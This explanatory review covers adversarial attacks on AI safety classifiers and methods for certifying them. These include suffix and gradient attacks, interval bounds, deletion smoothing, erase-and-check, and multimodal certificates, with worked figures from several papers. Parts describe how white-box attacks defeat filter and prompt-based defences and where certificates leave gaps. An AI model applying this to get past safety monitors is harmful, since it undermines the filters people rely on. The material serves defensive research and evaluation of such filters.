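*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that, among three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones took more compute to attack but were not correspondingly more robust, and that the benefit of size depended on the type of attack. Part of the extra compute is unavoidable because each query to a larger model requires more.

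### Robustness or recognition?

A classifier that learns what attacks look like can get better at catching them without getting better at recognising unsafe content. Redwood's team suspected that this explained much of the improvement they measured.

In the training data, about 10% of the first snippets described an injury, compared with 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites. If a classifier learned nothing from the rewrites except how to recognise their odd wording, that alone would justify multiplying the odds of an injury by about 15. A rewrite that would otherwise have scored 0.1% would then score about 1.5%, so the classifier would catch it at the strict threshold of about 0.2% but label it safe at a threshold of 50%. Recognition of style could therefore explain why later classifiers caught most of the old attacks and yet, at a threshold of 50%, labelled nearly all the rewrites as safe.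 A slight improvement in recognising injuries could produce the same pattern, so these two results don't show which explanation is right.

Other results from the project suggest that training gave the classifiers some real robustness. Writers using the tool took longer to fool each successive classifier, including those that the team had trained only on handwritten snippets and paraphrases. Those classifiers could not have learned the style of tool-assisted rewrites, because their training data contained none. But the writers may have used the same tricks with the tool as without it, and the final classifier was tested only on kinds of attack that were in its training data.

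The FAR.AI experiments allow a cleaner test because Howe and colleagues attacked both spam and legitimate messages and kept the correct label for each, so a classifier could not succeed by flagging everything that ended in gibberish. It could still learn to ignore the end of a message, so they also took classifiers trained against suffixes and ran new gradient attacks that put the added tokens elsewhere. When the tokens came 90% of the way through the text, the larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. The larger models had evidently learned more than to ignore the last few tokens, but they had not learned to disregard irrelevant text wherever it appears.

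The type of attack used in training mattered too. Classifiers trained against the gradient attack also resisted BEAST, which is weaker. Training against random suffixes lowered the gradient attack's success rate on small classifiers from above 95% to below 75%, but helped larger ones less. The researchers suspect that the small classifiers failed on almost any strange suffix, which a few examples could correct, whereas the larger ones failed only on carefully chosen suffixes and had to be trained on some of those.

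Recognising an attack's style stops people who reuse a known method, but it offers little protection against someone who can see that the method has stopped working and try another. Redwood's team proposed retraining after every small batch of attacks. Once the classifier blocked everything that looked like an attack, the writers would have to submit snippets that looked like ordinary stories, and the classifier could then catch them only by recognising the injury. The team did not test this proposal. At 26 minutes per failure, writing a thousand new examples would take more than 430 hours, not counting time to check the labels, and each batch would take longer than the last if the training worked.

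## How can robustness be proved for a range of inputs?

A developer who has trained a classifier against one search doesn't know what a better search would find. A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same answer on every input in a limited set, so no search within that set can succeed, however much computing power the adversary has.

A developer can prove robustness for a very small set of inputs by running the classifier on every one. For a larger set, the developer needs an argument that covers many inputs at once and is practical to carry out for every text that needs a certificate.

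### Interval bounds

*CERT-ED* traces the first certificates against synonym substitution to two 2019 papers, one by Robin Jia and colleagues and the other by Po-Sen Huang and colleagues. Both used interval bounds, which replace the numbers in the network's calculation with ranges.

Take a toy classifier that reads one word with embedding (a, b), computes

z = 2a − b + 0.5

and flags the text if z is above 0. The adversary may write "buy", at (0.4, 0.1), "get", at (0.6, 0.3), or "purchase", at (0.8, 0.5). Across these words, a lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and b between 0.1 and 0.5. The total is lowest when a is as small and b as large as possible, so

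z ≥ 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.8.

The classifier therefore flags the text whichever word the adversary picks.

The same reasoning works for a sum with many terms, z = c + Σ wᵢaᵢ, where each aᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. The lower limit of z uses lᵢ wherever the weight wᵢ is positive and uᵢ wherever it is negative, and the upper limit does the reverse. Between these sums, many networks apply a function such as max(0, h), which never falls as h rises, so applying it to the two ends of a range gives the ends of the new range. Software can carry the ranges through the network layer by layer until it has a range for the final total. If the lower end of that range is above the threshold, the classifier flags every text in the set.

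This takes roughly two or three times as much arithmetic as running the classifier once, however many texts are in the set. Even the substitution set that would take 116 years to search exhaustively needs only one such calculation.

The limit of 0.8 is valid but pessimistic. It comes from the point (0.4, 0.5), which isn't a word. The lowest total for any of the three words is 1.2, for "buy". With a threshold of 1, the proof would fail even though the classifier flags all three words. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that an attack exists.

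The ranges get looser as the network gets deeper. Suppose one layer computes h₁ = 2a and h₂ = a, and the next computes h₁ − h₂. The result is a, which lies between 0.4 and 0.8. But interval arithmetic treats h₁ (0.8 to 1.6) and h₂ (0.4 to 0.8) as independent, so it gives a range of 0 to 1.2, which is three times too wide. If each of 12 layers had this effect, the final range would be about half a million times too wide and its lower limit would be useless.

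Transformers, the networks behind BERT and most current language models, are particularly hard to bound. In each layer, a step called attention replaces the numbers for every token with a weighted average over many tokens. After a layer or two, one replaceable word can turn nearly every number in the network into a range. The weights become ranges too, because the network computes them from the tokens. Interval arithmetic treats the weights as unrelated, so its ranges can be wider than necessary. If two tokens both have the value 1 and each weight lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the average is exactly 1, because the two weights always add up to 1, but interval arithmetic gives a range from 0.6 to 1.4.

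A developer can keep a network's ranges narrow by training it to minimise the upper limit on the loss instead of the worst loss that an attack finds. Unlike an attack, the interval limit never underestimates the worst loss, so a low enough value proves that the network is robust across the whole range of inputs. But the network then has to behave well even at points that no word occupies, which can make it less accurate on real text.

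### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so the network's depth doesn't loosen the proof. The method makes many random variants of an input, runs an ordinary classifier (the base classifier) on each, and flags the input if the share of variants flagged (the smoothed score) is high enough.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved the best-known result in 2019, for inputs made of continuous numbers, such as pictures. The variants come from adding normally distributed (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation σ to every number. If the smoothed score s of an input x is above one half, the smoothed classifier also flags every x′ for which

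‖x′ − x‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(s).

The left side is the straight-line distance between the two inputs. Φ⁻¹(s) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability s, for instance 1.645 when s is 0.95. With σ = 0.25 and a smoothed score of 0.95, the certificate covers all inputs at a distance below 0.41 from the original.

Moving from x to x′ shifts the whole cloud of noisy variants. The proof uses only the fact that the base classifier flags a share s of the original cloud, so it assumes the worst case, in which the flagged variants all lie on the side the cloud is moving away from. Even then, the flagged share after a move of distance R is Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − R/σ), where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. This share falls to one half when R equals σ · Φ⁻¹(s).

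*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) cites a smoothed classifier that was provably correct on 71% of test pictures from a large photograph collection, for any change whose total size was at most half of one pixel's full range. A text classifier could add the same noise to its embeddings, but the certificate would then cover distances between embeddings, not numbers of edits.

### Smoothing by deleting words

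*RS-Del*, which Huang and colleagues developed for malware detection, makes the variants by deleting parts of the input at random. *CERT-ED* applies this method to words. It deletes each word independently with a fixed probability, and the base classifier classifies the remaining text.

Suppose the deletion probability is 0.9 and the base classifier flags 95% of the variants of an unsafe text. An adversary inserts r words. With probability 0.9ʳ, the random deletion removes all of them, and the result is then an ordinary variant of the original text, which the base classifier flags 95% of the time. In the worst case, it flags none of the variants in which an inserted word survives. The new smoothed score is therefore at least

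0.95 × 0.9ʳ.

This value is 0.505 after six insertions and 0.454 after seven. With a threshold of 0.5, an adversary cannot get the text past the smoothed classifier by inserting any six words in any positions.

Substitutions need one more step, because the adversary also removes some original words. After r substitutions, the two texts still share all the other words. Let c be the smoothed score of a text made up of only these shared words. Random deletion removes the r words that the adversary will replace from the original with probability 0.9ʳ, and at most the base classifier flags every other variant of the original. So

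0.95 ≤ 0.9ʳ · c + (1 − 0.9ʳ), and hence 0.9ʳ · c ≥ 0.9ʳ − 0.05.

Deletion removes all r new words from the altered text with the same probability, 0.9ʳ. The altered text therefore scores at least 0.9ʳ · c, which is at least 0.9ʳ − 0.05. A similar argument covers an adversary who only deletes words.

| Adversary's edits | Lowest possible score after r edits | Most edits with the score above 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
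| Insertions | 0.95 × 0.9ʳ | 6 |
| Substitutions | 0.9ʳ − 0.05 | 5 |
| Deletions | 1 − 0.05/0.9ʳ | 21 |

For a deletion probability q and an original score μ, Huang and colleagues prove a formula that covers all three. After i insertions, d deletions and s substitutions, the score is at least

q^(i−d) · (μ − 1 + q^(s+d)).

They also show that substitutions alone give the lowest limit when the adversary may mix the edits freely, so the certificate in the example covers any five edits. The formula may understate the true worst case because the standard method for finding the exact limit was intractable for edit distance.

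Smoothing works when two neighbouring texts produce largely the same variants. Deleting words protects against inserted ones because it can reduce both texts to the words they share. It also saves computation, since the base classifier has less text to process.

A provider can certify unsafe texts against more edits by lowering the threshold. In the example, flagging any text with a smoothed score above 0.2 would raise the number of insertions covered from 6 to 14 and substitutions from 5 to 13. It would also cause more false positives, since a safe text would pass only if the base classifier flagged no more than a fifth of its variants. The certificates for safe texts would cover fewer edits, which matters less if few people want their own harmless messages blocked. Huang and colleagues include adjustable thresholds in their proof for this reason.

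### Estimating the score from a sample

Any combination of words can be deleted from a text, so a text of n words has 2ⁿ possible variants, too many to compute the exact smoothed score when the text is long. *CERT-ED* (Huang et al.) instead uses 1,000 random variants to choose the answer and another 4,000 to compute the certificate. It then applies the formula to a 95% confidence lower bound on the true score.

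If the base classifier flags 3,800 of 4,000 variants, this lower value is about 0.944 instead of 0.95, and the certificate still barely covers six insertions. If it flags 95 of 100 variants, the lower value is about 0.90 and the certificate covers five. Requiring greater confidence also reduces the number of insertions covered. At 99.9% confidence, 3,800 flags out of 4,000 support only five insertions.

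The proof applies to the exact score, but a deployed classifier has to estimate that score from a random sample of variants each time. If an altered text has an exact score of 0.505, nearly four in ten samples of 1,000 variants would fall short of a majority. The procedure in *RS-Del* abstains when the lower confidence bound on the score is below the threshold. A safety classifier could treat such a text as unsafe, which would catch more borderline attacks but also produce more false positives.

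A provider usually doesn't know whether someone has altered the text it receives. The certificate is still useful because edit distance is the same in both directions. If the smoothed classifier passes a text as safe with a certificate of three edits, it would also pass every text within three edits of that one. The text therefore can't be something the classifier would have flagged before someone disguised it with three or fewer edits.

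### How many edits do the certificates cover?

Huang and colleagues retrained a RoBERTa language model on texts with randomly deleted words, because base classifiers trained in the usual way tend to do badly on such fragments. The table shows their results for news reports, which average 38 words, and for a spam task with texts that average 228 words. The "ceiling" is the largest number of edits the formula could certify if the base classifier flagged every variant.

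| Deletion rate | Ceiling | News: accuracy | News: median edits certified | Spam: accuracy | Spam: median edits certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 94.8% | 0 | 98.2% | 0 |
| 80% | 3 | 93.3% | 2 | 97.8% | 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 91.7% | 3 | 97.8% | 6 |
| 95% | 13 | 87.8% | 3 | 97.8% | 10 |
| 99% | 68 | 25.1% | 0 | 84.2% | 25 |

Without smoothing, the model scored 94.8% on news and 98.0% on spam. At deletion rates of 80% and 90%, the median certificate for spam reaches the maximum the method allows, so a better base classifier would not raise it. News reports are too short for the highest deletion rates. At 99%, most variants of a 38-word report contain no words, and accuracy falls to the level of guessing among four topics.

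The method works best when the evidence for a label is spread over the whole text. On film reviews, where one adjective can determine the label, a 90% deletion rate cut accuracy from 93.5% to 88.3%, and the median certificate covered only two edits. A request that is unsafe because of a single word is hard for the same reason, since that word remains in only one variant out of ten. Chatbot requests are also often short, and at a 90% deletion rate a 15-word request keeps only one or two words on average.

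An attack program got the spam message past an ordinary classifier by inserting two words. The smoothed classifier had a certificate of three edits for that message, so this attack could not have worked on it. Computing a certificate took between 2.4 and 5.8 seconds per text on a data-centre GPU, depending on the data. That is practical for testing a classifier but slow for screening every message. Ordinary use needs only the classifier's answer, but *CERT-ED* still uses 1,000 variants of a text to produce it, which would take a lot of computation for a guard model built from a large language model.

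Huang and colleagues also compared their method with RanMASK, an earlier form of smoothing that replaces words with a placeholder instead of deleting them. RanMASK's certificates cover only substitutions. On satirical news, the deletion method's certificates covered up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts as RanMASK's at the same accuracy. Certification was also about three times as fast on average across the five collections. On the short news reports, RanMASK did better at deletion rates of 90% and above, perhaps because placeholders preserve the text's length and word positions.

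### Adapting the deletion rate to the length

A rate that suits a long e-mail may leave almost nothing of a short one. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate depend on the number of words n:

rate = max(q_min, 1 − k/n).

Here q_min is the lowest permitted rate, and k is the average number of words a variant keeps when the text is long enough for the second term to apply. With q_min = 0.9 and k = 23, a text of 230 words has a rate of 90% and a text of 460 words has a rate of 95%. Variants of both texts keep 23 words on average, but the ceiling is about 6 edits for the shorter text and about 13 for the longer one. A text of 100 words stays at 90%, because a lower rate would reduce the number of edits its certificate can cover.

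The earlier proof must be changed because an adversary who inserts words now also changes the deletion rate. The shared words still produce the same variants in both texts, but with different probabilities. The size of the change in a variant's probability depends only on the lengths of the two texts and the number of words that remain in the variant. Huang and colleagues therefore group the variants by that number and assume that the base classifier flags the ones whose probability falls most. This gives a lower limit for each combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions. A program checks the combinations for one edit, then for two, and so on, and stops when it finds a combination that could change the answer.

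A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses training data to find the best number of surviving words for each group. Compared with fixed-rate methods, the two adaptive methods increased the average number of certified edits by more than 50% across four text collections and lost at most about two percentage points of accuracy. The median number of texts covered rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to only about four more edits if each edit multiplies the number of texts covered by roughly ten million, as in the spam results above.

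### Certificates for reordered words

Text-CRS, a smoothing method from 2024, handles insertions and deletions indirectly. Its certificates cover changes that stay within limits on how far the words move in total and how much their embeddings change. In an appendix to *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues calculate what these limits imply for edit distance. Suppose a text fills all 20 places in a model's input. If the adversary deletes the first word, the other 19 each move up one place and the deleted word's gap moves 19 places to the end, for a total movement of 38. The Text-CRS certificate can cover a total movement of at most 20, even when the base classifier gives the same answer on every variant, so it cannot cover this deletion.

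The certificate therefore doesn't cover every deletion of one word, and the same calculation shows this is true for any input with more than two places. Huang and colleagues call the resulting edit-distance certificates vacuous and left Text-CRS out of their experiments. Their judgment is fair if the adversary may edit anywhere, but Text-CRS can still certify some edits, because a deletion near the end moves few words. It also covers reordering, which counts as many edits under edit distance.

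### Erase-and-check

A safety filter mainly needs protection against unsafe texts that pass as safe. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this asymmetry to get a much simpler proof. Its procedure, erase-and-check, runs a filter on the input text and on shortened versions of it, and flags the text if the filter flags any of them.

To protect against an added suffix, it erases one token from the end, then two, and so on up to d. The guarantee takes two lines to prove:

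1. Let P be an unsafe text that the filter flags, and let the adversary add a suffix of k tokens, where k is at most d.
2. Erasing the last k tokens gives back P, which the filter flags, so the procedure flags the altered text.

The proof holds regardless of how the adversary chose the suffix or how the filter works. If the filter is random and flags P with some probability, the procedure flags the altered text with at least that probability.

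The same proof covers insertions elsewhere, provided that one of the erasures removes exactly what the adversary added. If the added tokens form a single block, the procedure must try every block of up to d tokens. If they may be scattered, it must try every combination. For a received text of n tokens, the number of checks grows roughly as d for a suffix, nd for one block, (nd)ᵏ for k blocks and nᵈ for scattered tokens. These are the exact numbers for a received text of 40 tokens, including the check of the unshortened text:

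| Where the added tokens may be | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 118 | 611 |
| Scattered | 10,701 | about 6 × 10¹¹ |

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters: Llama 2, a chat model that they instructed to label each request harmful or not harmful, and DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained for the task. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a collection of 520 blunt demands for things such as malware or bomb-making instructions. Llama 2 flagged 92% of them, and DistilBERT flagged all of the 120 that were not used to train it.

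These are also the certified rates. Any request that the filter flags in its original form stays flagged after any permitted addition, so measuring them required no attack. The rates are the same for every d and for all three kinds of addition, but they depend entirely on the unaltered requests in the test. A set of subtler requests would probably give a lower rate. Even for requests like these, 120 successes out of 120 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%, at 95% confidence.

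### The price of many checks

Every extra check is another chance to flag a safe text by mistake. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 1% of safe texts and errs independently on each shortened version. With 21 checks, the procedure flags

1 − 0.99²¹ ≈ 19%

of safe requests. With the 611 checks for an inserted block, it flags nearly all of them.

The measured error rates were far lower. With suffixes of up to 30 tokens, Llama 2 mislabelled fewer than 3% of safe requests and DistilBERT fewer than 2%. One reason is that the errors aren't independent, because a request and its shortened versions are nearly the same text. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe requests, labelled safe, and told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request was unclear or incomplete. Llama 2, which had no such training, lost accuracy faster than DistilBERT as the number of checks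 rose.

The safe requests were easy too. ChatGPT wrote them about topics such as solar energy and the life of Marie Curie, which have little in common with the harmful requests. Even so, a false positive rate of about 2% would be 20 times the rate at which Anthropic set its exchange classifier to flag ordinary conversations. To keep false positives at 0.1% with 21 independent checks, the filter could wrongly flag only about one shortened text in 21,000. A test with 120 safe requests is too small to show whether a filter is that accurate.

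Some false positives would remain even with a perfect filter. Erasing "not" from "do not mix bleach with ammonia" leaves a dangerous instruction, which the filter correctly flags, so the procedure flags the original warning too. Protection against inserted words necessarily has this effect, because the text is the same whether the author or an adversary wrote "not".

Kumar and colleagues do not certify safe texts because, they argue, users have little reason to make their own harmless requests look harmful. However, someone might make a rival's web page look harmful to get it blocked. Erase-and-check makes this easier because it blocks a whole text if the filter flags a single fragment.

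The running time depends heavily on where the additions may be. With DistilBERT, checking for inserted blocks of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per request on one GPU. The time hardly rose beyond 10 tokens, probably because the safe requests averaged only 14 tokens and had few longer blocks to erase. A 500-token message would need about 9,800 checks for blocks of up to 20 tokens. For scattered tokens, the time rose from 0.32 seconds with up to two erased tokens to 4.6 seconds with four and 28 seconds with six. Llama 2 was much slower, so the researchers tested it with at most three erased tokens.

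They also tested faster variants without a guarantee. An adapted form of greedy coordinate gradient could get every harmful request past the unprotected DistilBERT filter by adding 12 tokens. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions, or six out of 20, restored detection to above 90%. Those six had only a 30% chance of including the original request, so the filter must also have flagged many versions that still contained part of the suffix or had lost a few words of the request. Another variant, which repeatedly erases the token whose removal raises the harmful score most, detected over 94% of the requests after nine rounds. But the attack optimised its suffixes against the filter alone, and an adversary who optimised them against the whole procedure might do better.

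### Erasing or smoothing?

Kumar and colleagues compared their certificate with a form of smoothing that uses the same shortened texts but flags a request only if the filter flags a majority of them. With up to 20 erasures, this vote can't certify a suffix longer than 10 tokens, because some of a longer suffix remains in most of the shortened texts. The vote can also fail without an attack. If the dangerous word comes near the end of a request, most of the shortened texts no longer contain it, so the filter correctly passes them. On 50 harmful requests, even the vote's best possible result was well below that of erase-and-check for suffixes of any useful length.

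The comparison is less informative about the random deletion in *RS-Del* and *CERT-ED*, which erases words throughout the text and also covers substitutions. Erase-and-check covers only additions, because erasing words cannot restore the original request once the adversary has changed a word in it.

The two methods also differ in how much computation they need. To cover six scattered insertions in a received text of 40 tokens, erase-and-check needs about 4.6 million checks, while deletion smoothing needs 5,000 variants, as it does for any text. But at a deletion rate of 90%, each variant would contain only about four tokens, and the base classifier would have to recognise the danger from those. Deletion smoothing is therefore better suited to long documents with harmful content throughout, and erase-and-check to short requests with a suffix or one inserted block.

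## What do the proofs leave uncovered?

A certificate proves that a classifier's answer stays the same throughout a set of inputs. But that answer may be wrong, and an adversary may choose an input outside the set. A better proof can cover a larger set, but people still have to decide whether the answer is right.

### A stable answer can be wrong

A certificate can cover a wrong answer. Suppose a classifier smoothed by deleting 90% of the words flags only 5% of the variants of an unsafe text, and so passes the text as safe. The calculation that covered five edits in the earlier example also proves here that the classifier misses every version of the text within five edits. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs with both a certificate and the right answer. Someone has to label those inputs, so certified accuracy depends on the choice of test set,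 just as ordinary accuracy does.

A certificate can also cover inputs that should get a different label. *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "how to make a bomb", which becomes "how to make a cake" when one word is replaced. A classifier that labels both prompts correctly can't have a certificate for even one replaced word on either prompt.

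They use this idea to set a ceiling on what a certificate should cover. If an adversary replaces either "explosive" or "bomb" in "how to make an explosive bomb", the other word still indicates what the request was about. Replacing both removes that sign, so the ceiling is one. On AdvBench, the collection of blunt harmful requests that Kumar and colleagues used, the average ceiling is 2.12 tokens.

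### Estimating the worst case from both sides

Chen and colleagues used both attacks and certificates. Their attack modifies greedy coordinate gradient so that the model receives exactly the tokens the search scored. This change lowered the measured robustness of most of the non-random defences by more than 30%.

The attack added 20 tokens to each of 50 harmful requests. The table shows how often the chat model Vicuna-7B resisted the attack, first when the attacker knew only the model, then when the attacker had white-box access to both the model and the defence.

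| Defence | Attacker unaware of the defence | White-box attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Filter for improbable text | 98% | 0% |
| Example exchanges in the prompt | 96% | 0% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 86% | 0% |
| Optimised safety prompt | 86% | 0% |
| Random replacement of tokens | 92% | 82% |
| Random masking of tokens | 86% | 86% |

Two Llama models gave similar white-box results, and the highest figure for any non-random defence was 2%. Only one of the four non-random defences is a filter, and the other three change the chat model's instructions, so the experiment is not much evidence about trained safety classifiers. Chen and colleagues expect white-box attackers to get past trained classifiers too, mainly because researchers have broken most such defences for images. They also stress that the non-random defences remain the most practical, since real attackers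 usually know less than white-box attackers.

The high figures for the random defences are weak evidence of robustness, because the randomness disrupts the search. Chen and colleagues argue that no safety classifier should withstand every 20-token suffix, because a suffix can tell the model not to answer the question, which may change the verdict from harmful to safe. The attack probably missed some failures, so they also computed a limit that doesn't depend on any attack.

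For this they used a classifier, made by instructing a language model to label each request safe or unsafe, and smoothed it by randomly masking or replacing tokens. Let s be the smoothed score of the original text x. The proof uses no other fact about the base classifier, so it has to allow for the worst one consistent with s. This imaginary classifier flags variants that are common for x but rare for the altered text x′. To find it, a program sorts the possible variants z by the ratio

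p(z | x′) / p(z | x),

where p(z | x) is the probability that the random changes turn x into z. It takes variants from the lowest ratio upwards until their total probability under x reaches s. Their total probability under x′ is the lowest smoothed score the altered text can have. Computer scientists call this a fractional knapsack problem, because it resembles filling a bag of fixed capacity with whatever has the best value for its weight.

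With masking, the worst base classifier flags every variant that still contains a word the adversary replaces, because the altered text cannot produce those variants. The resulting limit is the same as for substitutions under deletion smoothing. If the program masks each word with probability 0.1 and s is 0.995, the altered text scores at least 0.095 after one replaced word and 0.005 after two, with no guarantee after three. Chen and colleagues show that no proof based on s alone can improve on this limit, except slightly when the base classifier can answer only yes or no.

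With a threshold of 0.5, this certificate wouldn't cover one replaced word. A threshold of 0.001 would cover two, but could cause more false positives. Chen and colleagues limited this risk by telling the language model to answer "safe" when in doubt. They report no false positives on normal requests from several collections.

### How far the certified changes reach

With GPT-4o as the classifier, the certificates covered an average of 2.00 replaced tokens under masking and 2.02 under random replacement, close to the ceiling of 2.12. With Vicuna-7B, they covered about one. For added suffixes, the certificates for a classifier built from Llama-3-8B covered an average of 6.57 tokens under masking and 6.41 under random replacement when the program changed a quarter of the tokens. (The paper's abstract attributes the 6.41 to GPT-4o, but its results list it under Llama-3-8B.) The attack used 20-token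 suffixes, about three times as long as the certificates covered.

Raising the rate of random changes to 50% extends the suffix certificate to about 12 tokens, and raising it to 100% extends the certificate to any length. At 100%, the smoothed classifier ignores the suffix and works like erase-and-check. Chen and colleagues doubt that unlimited protection is desirable, since a few added words can change what a text means.

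The certificates fall further below the ceiling for longer texts. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the ceiling rose to 14.6 tokens, but the best certificate covered only 6.84.

Even a certificate at the ceiling omits most of the ways people reword things. In a text of ten tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, an adversary can replace two tokens in about 110 billion ways, and a certificate of two covers them all. But it does not cover changing "buy cheap watches now" to "order inexpensive timepieces today", which replaces all four words and keeps the meaning. The ceiling is the largest number of words that an adversary can replace with any others without making the request harmless. A single harmless rewording therefore limits the certificate, even if other rewordings that replace just as many words leave the request harmful. An adversary who preserves the meaning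 can replace more words than the ceiling allows.

A defence can make attacks outside the certified set easier. Before the classifier or chat model reads a randomly changed text, another language model tries to repair it. The repair sometimes changes the request, and in one example "hack into" became "log into". That may help if the chat model answers the harmless version, but a classifier that reads only the repaired text no longer sees the harmful request. Without a defence, Llama-3-8B resisted 86% of attacks that put example exchanges in the prompt. It resisted 69% with masking and repair, and 73% with random replacement and repair. Chen and colleagues suspect that the repair made some harmful requests harder to recognise.

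### A proof about the last layer

Kezins and colleagues trained three toxicity classifiers, built from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and asked whether each one flags everything in a region of its own activation space. They drew the region around the activations of 10,000 toxic texts and did not use edits.

The last step of each classifier is a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid. For this single layer, the interval calculation from the previous section gives the exact lowest score in a box. To make the box fit more tightly, Kezins and colleagues rotate it to follow the directions in which the activations vary most, and rotate the weights to match. They also tried clustering the activations and drawing a box around each cluster.

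For all three classifiers, every one of their arrangements of boxes contained a point that the classifier scores as safe. They conclude that every classifier has provable "safety holes". But a box can contain such a point even when the classifier flags every text used to draw it. The first toy classifier, for example, computes 2a − b − 0.5 and flags totals above zero. It would flag three toxic texts with activations (1.5, 0.5), (1.0, 0.2) and (2.0, 1.6), whose totals are 2.0, 1.3 and 1.9. The smallest upright box around them includes the corner (1.0, 1.6), which has a total of −0.1 and so counts as safe, but perhaps no text produces that combination.

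Kezins and colleagues answer this objection by pointing to real misses. Some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes already scored far below the threshold. The table gives the lowest score for each classifier and two thresholds. The optimal threshold best balances the two kinds of error on a test of 100 toxic and 100 safe texts, and the pessimistic threshold is low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts.

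| Classifier | Optimal threshold | Pessimistic threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 toxic texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.003 |

The classifier does miss some of the 10,000 texts, but running it on them had already shown this without the proof. Any box that contains a missed text contains a point with a low score, so a single box around all of them was certain to fail. The method would be more informative if the researchers first removed the missed texts and then checked whether the box around the rest still contained low scores.

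The Llama figures also show that a small test reveals little about the worst case. At a threshold of 0.80, this classifier caught all 100 toxic texts in the test, but at least one of the 10,000 scored 0.003.

In a second version, Kezins and colleagues replace the box with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted combination of bell-shaped distributions fitted to the activations. A weighted sum of normally distributed numbers is itself normally distributed, so they can calculate the probability that a point drawn from the mixture scores above the threshold. If a mixture has one component, whose totals average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the threshold is at zero, the probability is 97.7%. They call this probability the certified coverage:

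| Classifier | Coverage at the optimal threshold | Coverage at the pessimistic threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% |

The coverage figures estimate average-case recall, provided that the fitted mixture resembles the real activations, and they do not bound the worst case. BERT has 100% coverage at a threshold of 0.13, although a real toxic text scored 0.070. The figures also do not match the ordinary test well, in which the classifiers caught 86%, 85% and 100% of the toxic texts at the optimal threshold. The mismatch may come from the test's small size or from a poorly fitted mixture. Counting how many of the 10,000 texts score above the threshold would avoid relying on the mixture. BERT's full coverage also comes with false positives, since it wrongly flagged 59 of the 100 safe texts at the pessimistic threshold.

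Even a box with no low scores would have provided only limited assurance. The proof starts from the activations just before the final score, so it doesn't guarantee that the earlier layers will place a new toxic text inside the box. The Llama box missed most of the 100 toxic texts held back from its construction. GPT-2's box contained 83 of the 100, but it also contained a large share of the safe texts, so a classifier that flagged everything in it would have many false positives. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that the certificates also don't cover kinds of harm missing from the original 10,000 texts.

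### Filters that read text and images together

A picture and a caption can each be harmless but hateful together. An adversary may change both, and a certificate for only text or only images does not cover that. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a joint certificate for filters that read both. The method randomly replaces tokens in the text and adds Gaussian noise to the picture. The smoothed score is the share of these noisy pairs that the filter flags.

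A certificate for the text and a certificate for the picture can't simply be added together. Suppose the smoothed score is 0.95, the threshold is 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. With the text fixed, the picture can change by a distance of up to 0.82 and remain flagged. Now suppose the adversary changes a word and lowers the score to 0.6, which a text certificate would allow because the score is still above 0.5. From there, the formula for Gaussian noise covers a distance of only 0.13. A picture change of 0.5, which could not get the pair past the filter with the original text, may now do so.

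The joint proof again looks for the worst base classifier. For each noisy text z₁ and noisy picture z₂, it computes

γ(z₁, z₂) = γ₁(z₁) · γ₂(z₂),

where γ₁ and γ₂ measure how much likelier that text and that picture are under the altered input than under the original. The worst base classifier flags all pairs with γ below a cut-off t, chosen so that it flags the right share of the original's variants. The share of the altered input's variants with γ below t is the lowest possible score. With text alone, many variants tie for the same ratio, and the worst classifier may need to flag part of a tied group. The continuous picture noise breaks these ties, so a program can find the cut-off by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie.

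Delattre and colleagues tested the method on the LLaVA-Guard filter, using 400 memes from a public collection. They removed the captions from the pictures and kept only the memes that the filter flagged when it saw picture and text together but passed when it saw each separately. Because this excluded memes that the filter missed, the results measure the stability of its "unsafe" verdicts but not how often it recognises a hateful meme.

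The main comparison uses the 100 memes for which at least one method gave a useful certificate:

| Method | Average picture distance certified | Average suffix tokens certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picture noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text changes only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The joint method's picture distance assumes only one added token, so its two figures are not guaranteed to hold together. Delattre and colleagues could certify 38% of the inputs against three added tokens combined with a picture distance of 0.5. With five or more tokens, they could certify almost none, even with the picture nearly unchanged. If the adversary may replace any token instead of adding a suffix, the joint method's average guarantee falls to 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for the text-only method. Delattre and colleagues attribute these low figures to the prompts, since changing one or two tokens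 often changes the filter's decision.

A distance of 3.76 is also small for a picture. If the picture has 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, with values from 0 to 1, the adversary could change every value by about 0.01 or turn four black pixels white. Cropping the picture or replacing it with another would usually change the values far more.

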